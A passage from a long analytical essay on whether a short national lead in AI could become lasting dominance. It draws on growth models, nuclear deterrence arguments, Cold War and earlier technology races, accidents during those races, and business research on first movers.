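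The size of a lead has no effect on whether it fades or grows into dominance. Even a two-year lead fades if feedback is weak, while a one-week lead grows into dominance if feedback is strong. If Sytsma is right, a country deciding how much to sacrifice for a few more months should first ask how strong the feedback is.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn parameters and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The follower caught up in 20 to 24 percent of runs, however long the head start was. In about half of all runs, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which is Sytsma's threshold for extreme dominance and requires growing about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. A longer head start made this outcome more common. Where investment adjusted quickly, it occurred in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent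 with a two-year head start. In the remaining runs, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 runs reached it through hardware reinvestment and only two through the flywheel, which usually ran into hardware shortages first. Sytsma's median time to the gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

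None of these percentages is a probability. Sytsma drew the parameter for self-reinforcing AI progress evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values are positive, and a positive value produces an intelligence explosion, so most runs had one by assumption. The top of that range assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed stays out of its rivals' reach, which is what sceptics dispute. Nobody has measured the strength of the flywheel either. Sytsma also leaves out alliances and loss of control of the AI. He acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, the gap would stop growing at some large but finite size. Another growth model from RAND suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Over 20 years, that would make a country about twice as rich as one that did not embrace them, rather than 100 times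 as rich.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective policy was to restrict the leader's chips and its ability to build more hardware. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. Acting sooner raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. Keeping the leader's AI out of foreign markets achieved much less. Real followers would probably do worse, because a country with a fifth of the leader's income may not control anything the leader needs.

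### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes a simpler economic argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have recently grown at a roughly steady rate, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and growth might keep getting faster. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Under the equation Davidson uses to illustrate this, an economy that starts at 60 reaches 600 by the time one that starts at 40 reaches 100. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

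Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of the world economy at the start. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, much as Britain's share rose in the Industrial Revolution, and that the United States and its allies already have it together. If they cut off trade, replacing foreign suppliers would cost them a lot. Davidson thinks they might accept this, because an economy that doubles every year would soon make up the loss.

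Davidson takes copying more seriously. American AI would be worth most when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are in other countries. For example, AI companies would compete to sell their services to a German manufacturer, and the resulting advanced robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a coalition led by the United States that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a lead would depend on keeping the coalition together for years.

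Even then the lead could end, because technology may eventually reach its limits and let the others catch up. The leader could keep its advantage by taking resources, which rivals cannot copy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. A country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could keep them after its rivals had the same technology. Of these theories, this is the clearest case of a temporary lead leaving a permanent advantage, but it requires rivals to let the leader take nearly everything, and Davidson is unsure whether they would.

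Davidson also considers whether a single company could make its lead permanent. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might protect by lobbying or by sabotaging its competitors, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months before a competitor caught up, it would have to double its capital every month to pass the world's $400 trillion. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, so he thinks the company would probably fail, though he later added that very fast software progress would improve its chances.

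### Factories and uneven leads

The same estimate gives a country a much smaller lead in industry than in AI. If AI models double in capability every two months but factories and robots double once a year, a six-month lead gives a factor of 8 in models and only 1.4 in factories. The leader would still have to build what it designed, so its factories would limit how much it gained from better models.

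China already has an advantage there. It installed 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000, according to Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl predicts an "asymmetric" balance in which neither country dominates. American companies would provide the most advanced AI services, while Chinese ones would spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines and factories.

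*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, describes five separate races between the United States and China. In the first four, the countries compete to invent the best AI, to use it in national security, to use it throughout the economy, and to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries rely on. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which Kahl and Mitre say both countries should avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first race and a much more precarious position in the others.

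Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could reply that the winner of the first race would also win the rest, because AI far better than any human engineer could design better robots and show ordinary workers how to build them. That is possible, but it would take time, and a follower six months behind could start doing the same before the leader had finished. China might even gain more from the economic loops than the United States would. Sytsma notes that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale gives it a route to dominance that does not depend on having the best model.

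Wang (2025), in *2025 letter*, gives a related reason to doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, in a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Unless the advantage is "decisive immediately", Wang expects the United States to lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Wang would rather the country built more power plants, revived its manufacturing and helped companies to use AI. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute adds that coming first matters more to countries already fighting for survival than to countries in a long rivalry.

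Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on huge investments and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. They think AI spreads more easily, through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. If so, America's lead in compute should outlast its lead in models, because a follower can copy a training method much faster than it can build a chip industry.

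### Nuclear weapons

A country that wanted to use its lead to defeat a nuclear power would have to escape retaliation. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon considers whether AGI could make this possible. The attacker would need either to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or to have an almost perfect defence against them.

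Fearon thinks a disarming strike and a perfect missile shield are both unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Superhuman intelligence would not supply the missing information, and the defender could randomize its movements and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. The defender could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat these precautions, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be a lesser concern.

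Economic dominance would do little to change this. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can win. On this view, even a hundredfold advantage in income would not let the United States conquer China.

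The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite position and points out that military planners have long considered strikes meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken today's deterrents. He expects the threatened countries to respond by building more or different weapons, which would be costly and dangerous. A short lead would have to outlast that response.

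A better answer from defenders of the economic theories is that dominance does not require conquest. In Davidson's scenario, the leader attacks nobody and breaks no international rules. Its nuclear-armed rival stays secure within its own borders, but the rival's share of the world economy shrinks to almost nothing. Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory much better than they protect its share of world output, although a rival that foresaw this decline could threaten to use them unless it received part of the gains. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would bring political or military power.

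### What would favour each side

A lead can become permanent only if progress is rapid and the follower cannot easily copy the leader. Both conditions are partly observable as they develop.

The most direct evidence for a lasting lead would be doubling times that keep getting shorter while the follower stays the same number of months behind. If the lag shrinks as fast as the doubling time, the leader's advantage doesn't grow. For example, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4 whether the lag is six months with a doubling every year or one month with a doubling every two months. If AI does more and more of the research but progress doesn't speed up, chips or experiments are holding it back, as Arbel and Tokson expect.

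The case for a permanent lead also depends on how long breakthroughs stay exclusive. It would be much stronger if rivals with enough chips tried and failed for years to reproduce a major advance.

For the economic loops, Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI deployment grows, how much of the gains goes into hardware, and how much a developer's models improve because people use them. If a company with many users improved its models no faster than an equally equipped company with few users, that would be evidence against the flywheel. Davidson's theory would look more likely if growth kept accelerating in one bloc and that bloc kept its robots and AI services from spreading, and less likely if other countries built most of the robots.

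In the nuclear case, the evidence to look for is that one side can reliably track the other's submarines and mobile launchers, and that the other side cannot counter the tracking. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that even a mistaken fear of this ability could provoke an attack. Sytsma warns followers that by the time they are certain a lead has become self-reinforcing, it may be too late to respond. A follower that heeds this warning will act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

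## What states did with head starts in weapons and spaceflight

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That lead of just over four years is the closest precedent for a lead in AI, because American officials considered most of the uses that people now propose, including bargaining with it, writing international rules while it lasted, extending it with a bigger bomb, and attacking the Soviet Union before it ended. They had not settled on any of these when they were racing Germany to build the bomb, which is why *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* cites the Manhattan Project as a race without an exit plan.

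### How long the monopoly was supposed to last

American policy depended on guesses about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* shows that nearly all of them put the date too late. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. By November he was telling the Senate that it would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing in 1946, estimated five years. The CIA called mid-1953 the most probable date, and repeated this in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

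People with more access to secrets tended to expect the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew that a secret trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he thought the war had left Soviet industry too weak for the job. Both obstacles were real, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and Stalin could put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Gordin adds that forecasters rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Many were still predicting "five years" in 1949, as they had in 1945.

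The Americans had also helped the Soviet Union catch up. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, and two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin turned a small research effort into a crash programme. Spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on details of its work. The US government itself published more details in the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, that August. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had supported publication because he thought the report would be little use to the Soviet Union.

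None of this gave Soviet scientists uranium or factories, and Gordin thinks shortages of these slowed them most. Holloway points out in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet test came twenty months after the government's target date. Control of materials therefore seems to have protected the American lead better than secrecy did. This is an argument for today's chip controls, although Groves wrongly assumed that the shortage would last.

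### Few bombs and no preventive war

The United States could not have done much with its nuclear monopoly for most of the time it lasted. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behaviour in these years, puts the American stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack. No crew hit its target, and half the simulated bombs would have missed by almost two miles or more.

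Even so, some Americans wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list LeMay and two other leading generals, Henry Arnold and Carl Spaatz, among those who favoured using force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

The military case for a surprise attack was poor. American planners had little idea where the Soviet atomic facilities were, and they expected the Soviet army to overrun continental Europe in any war, possibly within six months. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The American public was also tired of war, and some policymakers thought a surprise attack would violate American principles.

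Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence mattered too. Officials who expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s saw no need to act in 1948. Public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, too late to save the monopoly, and President Eisenhower rejected the idea in 1954. The same overconfidence made an agreement with Stalin seem less urgent. A leader that overestimates its lead is less likely to start a war to protect it, but also less likely to use the time well.

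### What the monopoly obtained from Stalin

Several American leaders expected the bomb to make Stalin easier to deal with. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets "more manageable", according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The historian Gar Alperovitz argued that this worked for a few weeks. In his account, which Gill reviewed for *New Left Review*, the Americans took a firmer line in the summer of 1945 and the Soviets became more willing to yield.

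It did not last beyond September, when the foreign ministers met in London. Holloway explains that Stalin feared looking weak and inviting more pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" and refused to compromise. By the end of the year Byrnes had concluded that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, and he took up a plan for international control.

The monopoly may have done more to prevent Soviet actions than to win concessions. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* describes how Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and gave up pressing Turkey for control of the straits out of the Black Sea. In June 1948 he did confront the United States, by cutting the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. But he left the air corridors open, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the flights that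 were defeating the blockade. He lifted the blockade in May 1949, having failed to stop the creation of a West German state.

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the bomb explains. The Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war, including the recent loss of tens of millions of people. According to the same study, there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade. If the monopoly had restrained Stalin, he should have grown bolder once it ended, and in January 1950, five months after his first test, he did agree to help North Korea attack the South. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China influenced him more than the Soviet bomb did, since the Soviet Union had only just produced enough plutonium for its third bomb.

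Holloway concludes that the bomb made Soviet leaders both more cautious and less willing to compromise. Stalin was readier to back away from a fight than to accept American terms, which counts against Anthropic's expectation that talks with China will go best when the American advantage is large.

Holloway credits the atomic monopoly with giving the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, most importantly in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The alliance still exists, more than seventy years after the monopoly ended.

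### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to set international rules for atomic energy while it was the only country with the bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mines and run every atomic activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

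President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it in ways that suited the United States. His version, announced at the United Nations in June 1946, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and promised swift punishment for violators. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this initial survey a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process before giving up much.

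Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the sequence. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, before control was established. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Soviet negotiators argued talks could not be fair while one side could use its monopoly to coerce the others. Their proposal would have ended the American lead at once in return for a promise. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

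The American lead made it hard to find a fair order for the steps in Baruch's plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. The Soviet Union could avoid that risk by refusing the plan and building its own weapon. Carnegie Endowment (2005) argues that Stalin, with a bomb in prospect, would not accept a plan that might have preserved the American advantage even briefly.

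### Whether an earlier offer would have worked

Historians disagree about whether the Americans missed a chance to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union on the atomic bomb. Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that the two countries might well have reached one if Truman had followed the approach of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson had once called the bomb a "master card" for settling the postwar world, but after Hiroshima he changed his mind and pressed for international control in cooperation with the Soviets.

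Documents from Stalin's files make that less likely. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that he followed the negotiations closely and even approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. But he had started his crash programme before Stimson's appeal, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Stalin's main aim at the United Nations seems to have been to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly.

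Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan had enough separate reasons to fail that better diplomacy alone would not have saved it. That seems the sounder reading, although nobody can test how Stalin would have responded to a more generous offer. The Americans were hardly more committed than the Soviets. By mid-1946 Truman's administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mostly for propaganda.

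### Why the treaties came later

The first important limits on nuclear weapons came after the Soviet Union became able to destroy American cities. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

In 1962 the Soviet Union had about 3,300 nuclear weapons and the United States had more than 27,000, by Holloway's figures, but neither government believed that it could attack first and escape retaliation. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that rough parity in the 1940s would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. By the 1960s a more symmetrical bargain was available, in which both sides could stop atmospheric tests on the same day without either having to disarm or open its territory first.

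Parity was only one of the changes that preceded the 1963 treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Holloway notes that they had concluded no significant arms control agreement before it. Monitoring had also improved. The treaty covered the kinds of test that each country could detect from outside the other's borders, and left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. So governments may not need to wait for a follower to catch up before they can agree on rules. With satellites and good seismometers, a leader in the 1940s might have needed to ask less of its rival.

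The Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserved an advantage for early nuclear powers by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967. The United States had been unable to write the rules alone in 1946, but in 1968 it wrote them with the Soviet Union, at the expense of countries further behind. A coalition of AI leaders that included China might do the same.

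The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to set the strongest norm of the period, against using nuclear weapons at all, which constrained the United States as the leader. Truman kept the bombs with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, although the military repeatedly pressed for custody of them (Wellerstein 2025, *The Most Awful Responsibility*). Soviet diplomats, who had no bombs to give up, campaigned to make the world see them as illegitimate. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained about how well the campaign had worked.

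### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 prompted Truman to seek a new lead. In January 1950 he announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. A committee of scientific advisers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had recommended against it. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb. They thought that outsiders could detect a violation, because a country would have to test the bomb, and that the United States could respond adequately with its existing arsenal.

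The United States tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb, a design that can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, on 1 November 1952. The length of its lead depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later, according to CIA historians quoted in Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. It did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955, three years after the United States. But the first American device was the size of a building, and no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aeroplane, about six months before the United States first dropped a two-stage bomb from one.

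Nothing suggests that the United States gained a lasting concession from those three years. Each side ended up with weapons hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Herbert York, who ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore in the 1950s, later argued that the United States could safely have waited, because its large stock of atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up with any Soviet hydrogen bomb. Waiting was about as close as the nuclear record comes to a proposal for using a lead to slow down, and Truman rejected it. He doubted that Stalin would also hold back, and Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb.

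### HMS Dreadnought

Britain built HMS *Dreadnought* in little more than a year and put it into service in December 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first equivalent, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted nearly three years.

The *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, which reduced the value of Britain's own fleet, until then much larger than Germany's. Critics at the time accused Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed the design through, of throwing that superiority away. His defenders could answer that the United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar guns, so Britain could choose only whether to be first. Germany had to redesign its battleships and widen the Kiel Canal to let them through, and the canal work took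 until 1914.

Germany then sped up its building programme, and in 1909 a public scare about German shipyards led the British government to order eight large ships in one year. When war began in 1914, Britain still had 29 dreadnoughts to Germany's 17. Its head start had run out five years earlier, so it owed this advantage mostly to its shipyards and its willingness to outspend Germany. For the same reason, America's compute may be a better guide to its future position in AI than its lead in models.

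### The tank

Britain first sent tanks into battle on 15 September 1916, and France followed in April 1917. Germany first used its own tanks in battle in March 1918, 18 months after Britain, and built only about 20 of its main model. The British used some of their lead badly by attacking in 1916 with a few dozen unreliable machines, which revealed the weapon before they had enough for a decisive blow. Tanks helped the Allies in 1918, but they did not win the war by themselves.

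The peace treaty then forbade Germany to have tanks, which should have lengthened the Allied lead. But German officers studied foreign experiments and trained in secret at a school in the Soviet Union. In May and June 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than its opponents had, and many French tanks were better armed and armoured. The Germans concentrated their tanks in divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and gave almost every tank a radio. Luck and French mistakes also contributed a great deal to the victory. Still, Ben Buchanan chose a fair example when he used the tank in his ChinaTalk interview to warn about slow adoption of AI, because after more than twenty years, how armies organised their tanks mattered more than who had invented them.

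### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to turn successes in space and rocketry into political gains. Holloway describes how he exaggerated Soviet strength and pressed the Western powers to leave Berlin. They refused, and his boasts helped persuade many Americans that they faced a "missile gap". The Soviet Union had flown the first intercontinental missile, but by 1962 it had 36 and the United States had 203.

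*Sputnik* set one lasting precedent. The Soviet Union flew it over other countries without asking permission, and their governments did not object. American officials had been looking for a way to establish that satellites could do this, because they were planning to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. The United States, which launched second, therefore gained at least as much from the precedent as the Soviet Union did.

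### Accidents in a hurry

Racing can kill people as well as cost money. Four accidents from the nuclear and space races show how hard it is to separate the effects of competition from those of ordinary bad engineering.

The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, later called Mayak, in the Urals. When the plant's first reactor needed major repairs in early 1949, workers removed the irradiated uranium by hand to reuse it, and received large doses of radiation. From 1949 the plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villages downstream used for drinking water. Much of this happened because the Soviet Union was hurrying to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons.

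It explains less about the disaster of 29 September 1957, when a tank of waste exploded and contaminated a large area. The cooling system had failed and the instruments had not warned anyone. By then the Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years, long enough to build better storage. Secrecy shielded the plant's managers from criticism, and the government did not admit to the explosion until 1989. Being ahead did not make the managers of the American plutonium plant at Hanford careful. The plant released radioactive waste into the air, the ground and the Columbia river, including in the years when the United States had no rival.

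**Windscale.** Less than two weeks later, on 10 October 1957, operators found that a reactor at Windscale in northern England was on fire. They had been heating its graphite to release energy that had built up from radiation. An inquiry under William Penney, who led Britain's bomb programme, blamed a second round of heating, which the operators had started too soon and carried out too quickly. It also criticised the instruments and the way the organisation divided responsibility.

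Competition had shaped working conditions at Windscale. Britain had built its reactors there in a hurry after the United States ended wartime cooperation. By 1957 it was using them to make material for a hydrogen bomb as well as plutonium, and engineers had altered the fuel to increase production. Britain wanted to impress the United States as much as to keep up with the Soviet Union. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, kept the full report on the fire secret, partly for fear of spoiling the chance of renewed nuclear cooperation with the United States. He secured the agreement in 1958 and called it "the great prize". The fire would have done more damage without the filters that the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding to the chimneys, at considerable cost and delay.

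On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's review board thought an electrical fault had probably started it. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. The board found poor design, workmanship and quality control, and concluded that the programme had neglected basic crew safety questions. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fire in flight, which had made the danger easy to overlook.

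After the Apollo 1 fire, the flight director Gene Kranz told his staff that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule, which came from President Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon by the end of the decade. But the United States was probably ahead by the time of the fire, having flown ten crewed missions in 1965 and 1966 while the Soviet Union flew one. NASA then launched no astronauts for more than 20 months, redesigned the spacecraft, and still landed on the Moon in July 1969. It had enough time to be more careful before the fire.

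The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, on 23 April 1967, although all the uncrewed trials of the new spacecraft had gone wrong in some way. One solar panel failed to open. On the way down, the main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and Komarov died. The Soviet investigation traced the accident to the parachute system, and engineers later suspected that workers had contaminated the inside of the container during manufacture.

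Competition probably mattered more here than at Windscale or in the Apollo fire. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, and Soviet leaders wanted a success in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. Another uncrewed flight would have been the obvious precaution. But a single test can miss a manufacturing fault, and the programme's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had also died in 1966.

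These accidents only partly support the idea that a longer lead makes people safer. The Soviet Union was trying to catch up when the Mayak and Soyuz accidents happened. But the Apollo fire happened to the side that was ahead, which was racing to meet its own deadline. When managers hurried and were lucky, no inquiry followed, so these cases cannot show how much racing raised the risk.

### How far the cases apply to AI

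| Technology | Lead | Use made of it | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States over Soviet Union, 4 years | Diplomatic pressure, a plan for international control, protection of Western Europe | The NATO alliance |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States over Soviet Union, 9 months to 3 years | A more powerful arsenal | Larger weapons on both sides |
| Dreadnought | Britain over Germany, nearly 3 years | More ships of the new type | A larger fleet, which Britain had to keep paying for |
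| Tank | Britain over Germany, 18 months | Attacks on the Western Front | Little, and Germany used tanks better in 1940 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union over United States, under 4 months | Prestige and political threats | Freedom to fly satellites over other countries |

No leader in these five cases turned its head start into permanent dominance. Most of what lasted came from alliances, industry or precedents that the leader established while it was ahead. But five cases are a small sample, and they are famous partly because a rival caught up and a contest followed. A lead that made the rival give up would look less like a race and might be left out of a list like this one.

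The leads in the table were mostly longer than America's present lead in AI, but states also needed years to build bombers, ships and missiles in quantity. Software can spread to millions of users in days, so a lead of a few months could be worth more in AI than it was in 1946. It could also be worth less, because a rival can copy a model more easily than a shipyard. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. If they are right, two AI powers might find it harder to reach the kind of balance that made the 1960s treaties possible.

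Governments also paid for and controlled the technology in every case. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI is probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost entirely from the private sector. Truman could decide by himself whether the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, but a president who wanted to use a lead in AI would have to restrain several competing companies that have customers and investors to satisfy.

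## Pioneers and followers in the history of industry

Companies launch new products far more often than governments race for new weapons, so business history offers many more examples of what happens to a lead. It is an imperfect guide to rivalry between countries, since a company that comes second doesn't risk invasion. But most of the pioneers were private firms selling to the public, as AI companies are, and their records help show which advantages last once competitors arrive.

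### Why being first might pay

The standard theory, set out in *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), describes three advantages that a pioneer might keep. It may have *technological leadership*, because it holds patents or because experience in production keeps its costs below its competitors'. It may secure scarce inputs, such as the best sites or the few good suppliers, before others want them. Or its customers may face *switching costs*, the expense and trouble of changing to another product.

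Followers have advantages of their own. They can free-ride by copying what the pioneer paid to discover. They can wait until it is clear which design works and what customers want, or enter when a newer technology appears. The pioneer may also respond slowly, because it has invested in old equipment or does not want to hurt sales of its existing product. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of freeze-dried coffee, where Maxwell House's Maxim came first but Nestlé's Taster's Choice found a better position in the market and overtook it.

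These forces pull a company in opposite directions. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, modelled the choice as a game in which the threat of competition pushes firms to enter early, while the chance to learn from others makes them wait. Firms benefit at first from entering before a rival, and later from letting another firm take the risk.

Followers have also become much faster. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long competitors took to enter the American market for 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They think the main reason is that knowledge and skills began to move more easily between firms. Even 3.4 years is several times as long as America's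 present lead in AI models.

### Golder and Tellis on market pioneers

Studies published before 1993 mostly showed pioneers doing very well. In the most widely used database, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, and 70 percent of market leaders were pioneers. But the database covered only businesses that still existed, and each reported its own order of entry. About 52 percent of the businesses called themselves pioneers, including several competitors in the same market.

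Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, looked for the companies that had disappeared. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and searched books and periodicals for accounts written while each market was forming. A 1967 magazine article, for instance, called Howard Johnson's the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description that a modern reader would probably associate with McDonald's.

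Golder and Tellis identified the pioneer in 36 categories. Seventeen were fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens and light beer. Another 12 came from a list of brands that had stayed at or near the top of their markets for sixty years, and seven had famous pioneers. They added the last two groups to test whether their result would hold in a sample that favoured pioneers. They compared each pioneer with the *early leader*, the firm with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

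| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and an average of five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies from 1950, and Procter & Gamble entered in 1961 and came to dominate the market with Pampers. Only four pioneers still led their markets: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour televisions. In the postwar markets, the typical pioneer led for five years.

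Most pioneers in the table failed to turn a head start of several years into lasting leadership, but this does not show that waiting is a good strategy. Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders because they had already won the largest share of a growing market, which biases the comparison in their favor, and many other late entrants failed. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

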